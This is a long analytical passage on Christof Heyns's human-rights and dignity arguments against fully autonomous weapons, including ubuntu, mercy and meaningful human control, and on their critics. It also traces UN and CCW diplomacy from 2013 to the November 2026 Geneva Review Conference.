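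More people would die because of this if human restraint saves many lives, but Heyns did not estimate how many it saves. A state could also program its weapons to hold fire more often than the law requires, though he suspected that the arms market would favour weapons that use all the force the law allows. His other reason applies however few lives restraint saves. Even a soldier with almost no chance of mercy can hope for it, and Heyns thought the world would be bleaker if that hope became impossible. Accepting this argument requires believing that a very small chance of mercy is worth protecting for its own sake.

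### What the side with the machines loses

Heyns argued that autonomous weapons also harm the dignity of the people in whose name they kill. Dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for the results, and people who leave the choice to a machine may lose the chance to do either. Yet citizens already leave such choices to soldiers, and deciding to delegate is itself a moral choice for which others can blame them. The argument therefore works only if delegating to a machine ends people's agency in a way that delegating to a soldier does not.

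His last argument concerns how killing affects a society over generations. Most people recoil from killing. Those who have known war teach their children what it does, and Heyns thought this helps societies learn to avoid it. He argued that people will have less reason to work for peace if machines do the killing. In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer add that a society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed.

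The evidence for this causal claim is thin. In 2013 Heyns noted that the leaders who founded the United Nations had made the central military decisions of the world wars, and that nearly 70 years without a global war followed. Nuclear deterrence could also explain the absence of a global war, and many of the men who took Europe to war in 1939 had fought in the previous war. Still, the argument has an advantage over the others, because someone who finds "dignity" meaningless could accept it.

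### Dignity in African human rights law

Heyns subtitled the article "an African perspective" partly because the African Charter gives every individual a right to respect for "the dignity inherent in a human being". The European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise dignity as a right, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions it only in passing. He also relied on the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), an authoritative but non-binding interpretation of the right to life. It states that the Charter protects "dignified life" as well as life in the narrow sense, and that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to "meaningful human control".

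The general comment is weaker support than it looks, partly because Heyns had a hand in it himself. Its preface thanks him for his contribution to the text, and Just Security's *The New African Commission General Comment on the Right to Life* (2015) discloses that the Pretoria centre he had once directed supported the working group that drafted the comment. When he cited it in 2017, he was therefore partly citing his own work. Heyns also had to supply the link between dignified life and human control, which the comment never makes. It illustrates dignified life with examples such as health systems and disaster relief, and it discusses human control in a section on armed conflict that does not mention dignity.

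Thompson Chengeta, who had helped Heyns write the 2013 report, tried to give that link a philosophical basis in *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*. Chengeta started from ubuntu, a Nguni word for humanity that also names the idea that a person is a person through other people. The Zimbabwean author J. W. T. Samkange set out ubuntu as a political philosophy in 1980, writing that people affirm their own humanity by recognising the humanity of others. South Africa put the word into its interim constitution at the end of apartheid. Chengeta concluded that people may not treat even their enemies like vermin, and that giving robots the power to decide who dies is inconsistent with ubuntu.

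If dignity lies in how people relate to one another, it matters whether a person or a machine does the killing, because a machine cannot take part in such a relationship. Heyns also found this idea outside African thought, citing the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that force on the battlefield can be justified only if it remains a relationship between persons. But many people doubt that a gunner has any relationship with the strangers he shells, and an appeal to ubuntu will not persuade them that he does.

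Later writers have taken the African approach further. *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* uses ubuntu to argue for collective human accountability. *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a Pretoria doctoral thesis, applies a communitarian idea of dignity to AI in general and finds clear cases in which AI enhances dignity and others in which it undermines it.

Heyns also had a political concern. In 2013 he wrote that talk of "riskless war" suggests that only the lives of those with the technology count, and he imagined deadly robots facing people on foot. In 2017 he added that the affront to dignity would be worse if rich countries used such weapons against poor ones, and he urged African states to help shape the rules. Chengeta found that few of them took part in the UN meetings. So far the war in Ukraine has not been one-sided in this way, since both sides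 build cheap drones, and Heyns himself had predicted that the weapons would spread.

### Whether dignity can carry the argument

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, accepts that autonomous weapons carry many risks but objects to "inflationary" uses of the word dignity. As Sharkey reports, Birnbacher thinks the word should apply to individuals and not to the human species, and should not stand for the whole of morality or merely express revulsion. He treats dignity as a short list of minimum rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. On this view, living under autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but so could living under remotely controlled drones. Soldiers have a weaker complaint, because they know what war involves. Birnbacher thus keeps a dignity objection but drops Heyns's distinctive claim that a machine's decision to kill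 is in itself an affront.

Sharkey supports a ban and agrees that these weapons violate dignity, but points out that other weapons do too and that people disagree about what dignity means. In a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop similarly argued that if dignity lies in the ability to make one's own choices, as Kant held, any force that destroys this ability violates dignity, whoever uses it. Pop thought an older idea of dignity as rank might avoid this problem, since it treats death at the hands of a lesser entity as degrading, but campaigners were not making that argument.

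Rosert and Sauer reply that IHL already depends on vague concepts, including "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair response to the complaint about vagueness, but it does not answer Birnbacher, who has a fairly definite idea of dignity and finds that autonomy as such does not violate it. Rosert and Sauer's case against relying on accuracy is better. If campaigners oppose the weapons because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the objection no longer applies once the weapons can, and it implies that using them against soldiers is acceptable. Sharkey prefers to argue from what machines cannot do, and in 2019 saw no good reason to expect them to acquire moral understanding, but a ban on that basis would lose its justification if they did.

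Shells and missiles cannot show mercy either, and the people who order their use often never see the victims. Heyns admitted that in modern war most targets have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. He could still reply that with artillery, someone decides to fire at a particular place and time, and could refuse. Landmines are closer to autonomous weapons, since a mine may kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. In 2013 Heyns listed mines' lack of morality as one of the reasons they were banned. Rosert and Sauer attribute the success of the campaign against mines to a different argument, that mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The ban is therefore poor evidence that states accept Heyns's principle.

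Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, challenges the comparison's picture of human soldiers. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gives in to fear or anger, and that psychological research shows no such soldier exists. This weakens the claim about two barriers. Emotion led Stigler to spare a bomber, but it leads other soldiers to shoot prisoners, so the human discretion that Heyns wanted to keep causes some deaths as well as preventing others. Heller's argument does not refute Heyns, who had no illusions about human soldiers and needed only the possibility of mercy.

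Schwarz and Renic criticised Heller's article in a symposium paper, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and Heller answered the critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than human soldiers ever have. If so, following Heyns's position would lead to deaths that autonomous weapons would have avoided.

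### If the machine would save lives

Heyns himself supposed a case in which fully autonomous weapons clearly surpassed humans at targeting and analysts could show that very large numbers of lives were at stake. He asked whether a human rights lawyer would give up those lives for "vague considerations such as dignity", and answered that full autonomy should stay forbidden even then. The African Commission's general comment does not settle the matter, because the same paragraph calls for human control and says that states should consider new weapons only if they strengthen protection of the right to life. The weapons Heyns imagined would strengthen that protection but would not be under human control.

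Heyns denied that the choice was simply between the lives of civilians and the dignity of soldiers. The machines would still make errors, he wrote, and perhaps nobody would be held accountable for them. But in his hypothetical case the machines would make fewer errors than human soldiers, and states could close much of the accountability gap by changing the law. His argument therefore depends mainly on his analogies with other things that human rights law forbids even when they save lives.

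The first analogy is with torture, which remains forbidden even if it would reveal where a bomb is. This shows that saving lives does not justify every means. However, torture is wrong whoever does it, whereas a human could lawfully kill the soldier in Heyns's example with the same missile. The analogy therefore helps only readers who already believe that killing by machine is in the same category as torture.

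Mass surveillance is a closer comparison, because reading someone's letters may be acceptable in one case and intolerable as a system. A society may accept a little more danger to itself in return for privacy. But the people who would die for lack of a better weapon are mostly civilians in somebody else's war. Nobody has asked them, and some, such as a family living next door to an enemy headquarters, might well prefer the machine.

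Heyns's last analogy is a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the defence minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down to save people on the ground. The court struck it down, partly because it violated the dignity of those on board. Heyns thought the law was wrong partly because the legislature had decided in advance, for a hypothetical case, that certain people could be killed.

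The ruling supports Heyns on one point, since the court refused to let the number of lives saved override dignity. It helps him less on whether machines may decide to kill. Under the law, a human minister would have decided whether to shoot down a particular aircraft, and the court still found the law unconstitutional, so a human decision did not cure the violation. The court was protecting innocent passengers from being used to save others. It said that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they were responsible for the danger. Enemy soldiers are not criminals, but a lawful target in war resembles the attackers more than the passengers.

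Heyns's analogies show that saving many lives does not settle the argument, but not that a machine's decision to kill is the kind of wrong that can outweigh those lives. For that, he has to rely on the losses he described to the target and to society.

### What the ban would cover

Heyns called his 2013 report "a call for pause". By 2017 he thought that states and scholars had studied the subject enough for him to take a firmer view. He still opposed a ban on all autonomy in weapons, but he now wanted a permanent ban on full autonomy, meaning machine targeting without meaningful human control. He had no special objection to weapons under such control. The British organisation Article 36 first proposed meaningful human control as a standard.

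How much this prohibits depends on what counts as control. Heyns gave the example of a senior enemy commander in a building that also holds civilians and computers containing his organisation's plans. IHL might allow an air strike that destroyed the building. A weapon that could go inside, find the commander and attack only him would spare the civilians and the computers. Heyns thought using such a weapon could count as meaningful human control, because a person had identified the target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after its release.

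The example answers the objection that nobody has deliberated about the particular person, but not the objection about mercy, since the man in the building can't appeal to the weapon any more than a soldier in a trench can. Heyns wrote that the problem of reducing people to objects disappears once human control is meaningful. But if mercy matters as much as he said, someone would have to be able to call off the weapon until the last moment.

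He came close to requiring this elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that the human role could be limited to the original programming if people also had real power to override the machine and enough time to use it. A slow drone with a working radio link might meet this condition, but a swarm that attacks within seconds would not. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a much broader reading of human control as the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war. On that reading, a fully autonomous drone could be under human control if its user followed the rules for deploying it.

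Heyns's criteria for human control can conflict. The drones in the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut had lost contact with their operator, so nobody could override them, which suggests they were fully autonomous. But Heyns also counted choosing an area without civilians as human control. If the test area contained only soldiers, the drones might fall outside his proposed ban.

Heyns also argued that states should give up a weapon that is acceptable in some cases if the danger of misuse elsewhere is too great, as they did with anti-personnel mines. That argument could justify prohibiting the Bakhmut drones, but the reason would be what other users might do with them, not the dignity of the soldiers they killed.

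## From the Human Rights Council to treaty talks, 2013 to 2026

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Each state then had up to three minutes to respond. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) lists 20 states that spoke about autonomous weapons, among them China, Russia, the United States, Cuba and Sierra Leone. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the organisation Article 36, counts 24. None opposed further discussion.

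Pakistan went furthest, calling for a ban like the one on blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited in 1995 before armies had used them in battle. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium, and Switzerland said that states should never delegate the use of lethal force. Only the United Kingdom said it opposed both a moratorium and a ban, because it thought existing law was sufficient. Article 36 described the British as isolated even from close allies such as the United States, France and Germany. This overstates the difference, since those allies had agreed only to keep talking. The European Union, to which Britain then belonged, also told the Council that existing law was sufficient.

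Brazil and France proposed continuing the discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the European Union also wanted an arms control forum. France was well placed to follow this up because its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired the CCW's annual meeting that November. The parties agreed there that experts should meet the following year to talk about lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The four-day meeting fell short of Heyns's request that states stop testing and producing the weapons.

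Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) calls that gathering, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, the first multilateral meeting on fully autonomous weapons. Heyns spoke there about human rights. Meaningful human control was the main point of common ground, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. Heyns told the Arms Control Association afterwards that there had been "a lot of interest" in requiring such control over each attack, while an American official said it was premature to consider where the discussions might lead. The experts met again in 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has conducted the talks since.

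### How much of this Heyns caused

Heyns directly caused the first debate. The Council routinely discusses its rapporteurs' reports, so no government had to propose the subject. Campaigners could publish reports and lobby diplomats, but could not put an item before a UN body themselves.

His part in the CCW mandate is harder to judge. Brazil and France made their proposal in the debate on his report, and the parties adopted the mandate less than six months later. The Arms Control Association's account begins with Heyns's report, followed by civil society pressure on the CCW's members and then the expert meeting. But the campaigning began without Heyns. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, had been calling for limits since 2009, and *Losing Humanity* came out five months before his report. Two days before the Council debate, the campaign explained its aims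 at an event attended by representatives of 25 countries, so it was probably responsible for some of the support Heyns received.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) credits Heyns with having "first raised the alarm" in 2013, but Alston had raised the subject at the UN in 2010 and Human Rights Watch itself had called for a ban in 2012. The University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* makes the narrower, accurate claim that he put the issue on the Council's agenda.

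The CCW would probably have taken up autonomous weapons without Heyns, though perhaps later. The Pentagon already had a policy on them, and an international campaign was forming. Heyns added a UN document that asked for a pause. Governments could welcome his report and agree to discuss it without endorsing an advocacy group's demand for a ban, and several did.

### What the move to the CCW cost

The CCW regulates weapons in armed conflict. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. This left out policing, the area where Heyns thought the law was clearest and had concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role. The treaty's members also decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

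In his April 2014 report, Heyns called the mandate "an important and serious step forward", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) noted in its synopsis. But he also asked the Human Rights Council to "remain seized" of the subject, UN language for keeping it on the agenda. He repeated his call for moratoria and applied it to both war and law enforcement, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

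States divided over this request when the Council discussed it that June. The league (WILPF) reports that Brazil, Pakistan and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation agreed with Heyns. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted autonomous weapons and other weapons issues discussed only in disarmament forums such as the CCW. China and Russia did not say which forum they preferred. The three objectors were disputing where to discuss the weapons, which they could do without denying that human rights law applies. But in practice, sending the subject to a forum on the law of war meant that few diplomats would discuss policing.

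Human Rights Watch (2015) told CCW delegates the following year that states would also use such weapons for riot and border control, and that the Council should keep the subject on its agenda. Heyns was still making this argument in 2016, when he warned of a "protection gap" in domestic policing. The Council did not drop the matter completely. In October 2022 it asked its advisory committee to study what new military technologies mean for human rights, though this was much less than the role Heyns had in mind.

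The restriction was still in the expert group's draft in December 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the official version of that draft, opens with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" in square brackets, which diplomats use for unsettled wording. Even without those words, a protocol to the CCW would probably not cover a police robot.

Heyns might have lost more if the subject had stayed at the Human Rights Council. Most states have no seat on the Council at any one time, and governments that build advanced weapons were very unlikely to let a human rights body write their arms control rules. The CCW at least brought their military experts into the talks. Heyns wanted both bodies to work on the problem.

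### Two general comments

The Human Rights Committee, which could address both war and policing, adopted General Comment 36 on the right to life in October 2018. In paragraph 65, the Committee wrote that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It advised states not to develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or in peace, without establishing that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

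Paragraph 65 is close to what Heyns had proposed in 2013, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. The Committee included development, which Heyns had left off his list of activities to suspend, but it asked for less on procedure. Heyns wanted states to wait until they had agreed on an international framework, whereas paragraph 65 does not specify who must establish that a weapon is lawful. A government could therefore claim to have met the condition by reviewing the weapon itself, much as it does under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol.

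The Committee also left undecided Heyns's later argument that a machine's decision to kill is always arbitrary, however accurate the machine. As Human Rights Watch points out, the general comment treats a killing as arbitrary if it involves "inappropriateness" or "injustice", even if it breaks no specific law. A lawyer who accepted Heyns's argument could say that no fully autonomous weapon would pass this test. But the Committee did not say that, and its conditional wording suggests it thought some weapons might pass.

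Heyns had less to do with this text than the resemblance suggests. The Committee began work on it in 2015 under two other members, Nigel Rodley and Yuval Shany, and Heyns did not join the Committee until January 2017. He took part in the discussions that completed it, and the drafters could have drawn on his 2013 report. No public record seems to show that he wrote the clause on autonomous weapons.

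Heyns was the Human Rights Committee's rapporteur for General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly, which made him responsible for the draft. In the comment, adopted in July 2020, the Committee stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons could use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. It made no exception for weapons that a state has shown to be reliable. Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly, had recommended much the same thing in 2016.

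The Committee adopted an absolute rule in the comment Heyns drafted, but only a conditional one in the other. This difference probably has more to do with the comments' subjects than with who drafted them, because the law already restricts police far more tightly than soldiers. The absolute rule covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it would not apply to a robot guarding a border or to the German system Heyns had described, which releases tear gas automatically.

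More than 170 states are parties to the Covenant that the Committee interprets. They include the United States, Russia and Israel, which now oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. These three states cannot veto a general comment, but they do not have to follow it. The United States has also long denied that the Covenant applies to its actions outside its territory.

### Majorities in New York

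The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so supporters of a treaty went there to show how many states were on their side. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second followed in December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. In the third, passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, the Assembly called on the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

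On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a text that called for a move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

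More states voted for these resolutions than support a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of a binding instrument in 2025, a clear majority of UN members but well short of 163. A state that votes for negotiations has not accepted any particular rule, and some presumably voted for them expecting never to have to accept one. The resolutions are not binding, and the Assembly cannot tell the CCW what to do.

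### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. They had an agreed text to start from because the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the group's chair at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

Much of that text would have been familiar to Heyns. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, which is almost his 2013 definition. But it excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time. States are to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They are also to guard against automation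 bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which Heyns had warned the CCW about in 2016. The experts also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to the machine.

Negotiators did not agree on what to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained in a working paper that they had mostly restated the general principles of international humanitarian law. It wanted a protocol to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The ban on weapons that target people came closer to Heyns's argument from dignity than any other prominent proposal at the conference.

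Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. They argued that members should settle the remaining disputes in negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, urged delegates in a video message to adopt "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

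The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued in a working paper that governments could apply such a document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The last point reverses the burden of proof that Heyns had proposed.

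Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent the final night arguing over a few words. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The members gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 it is due to recommend whether the members should adopt its text as a protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and delegates had settled on "elaborate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

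Thöni called the result a significant achievement, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that the glass could be half full or half empty (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

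Since 2023 the experts had been allowed to draft only the elements of an instrument, but they may now draft the instrument itself. They must still reach consensus, so any state that opposes a binding protocol in 2028 can stop the group from recommending one. The national moratoria that Heyns proposed would not have needed consensus.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines went outside it in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the prohibitions that the CCW's experts left out, but at first it would mostly bind states that do not intend to build such weapons. Japan gave a version of this argument for staying in the CCW in 2024, when its government said that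 it wanted effective rules, made by consensus with the states that have the technology, and that the rules need not be legally binding.

The case for moving the talks out of the CCW is that they have produced little there. The CCW's members have been discussing the subject since 2014, and in that time weapons that choose their own targets have begun to kill people in Ukraine. A treaty that the main military powers reject might still influence them by making the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public. It is very uncertain whether that would be enough to change how they fight.

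### Who took up his case

Several people who worked on this subject in 2013 are still involved. Beatrice Fihn delivered the campaign's first statement to the Human Rights Council on the day Heyns presented his report, and asked states to adopt the moratorium. In November 2026, as founder of the advocacy group Lex International, she described the Geneva decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Chengeta, Heyns's former collaborator, developed the African side of the case through his work on ubuntu.

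*A Hazard to Human Rights*, which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is the fullest recent restatement of the human rights case. Like Heyns, it considers war and policing together and combines the right to life with dignity and accountability. It also develops some arguments further than he did. For example, biased training data could make a weapon more dangerous to people of colour or people with disabilities, and developing weapons that recognise people may require mass surveillance. A weapon could also frighten people away from a protest even if it never fired.

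Human Rights Watch relies more than Heyns did on the technical limits of machines. It thinks a machine is unlikely ever to interpret people's behaviour as well as a human does, whereas he was willing to suppose that machines would become much better at targeting than soldiers. That prediction is risky because AI is improving fast. But the organisation also holds that a machine's decision to kill would violate dignity even if the technical problems disappeared.

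Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing, negotiated in a forum that decides by vote. This would remove both of the disadvantages that the CCW had for Heyns's case. Heyns would have banned weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch would also ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. Heyns gave the example of a weapon sent into a building to kill one enemy commander, which he thought could be under meaningful human control. The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes would ban such a weapon because it identifies and attacks a human being.
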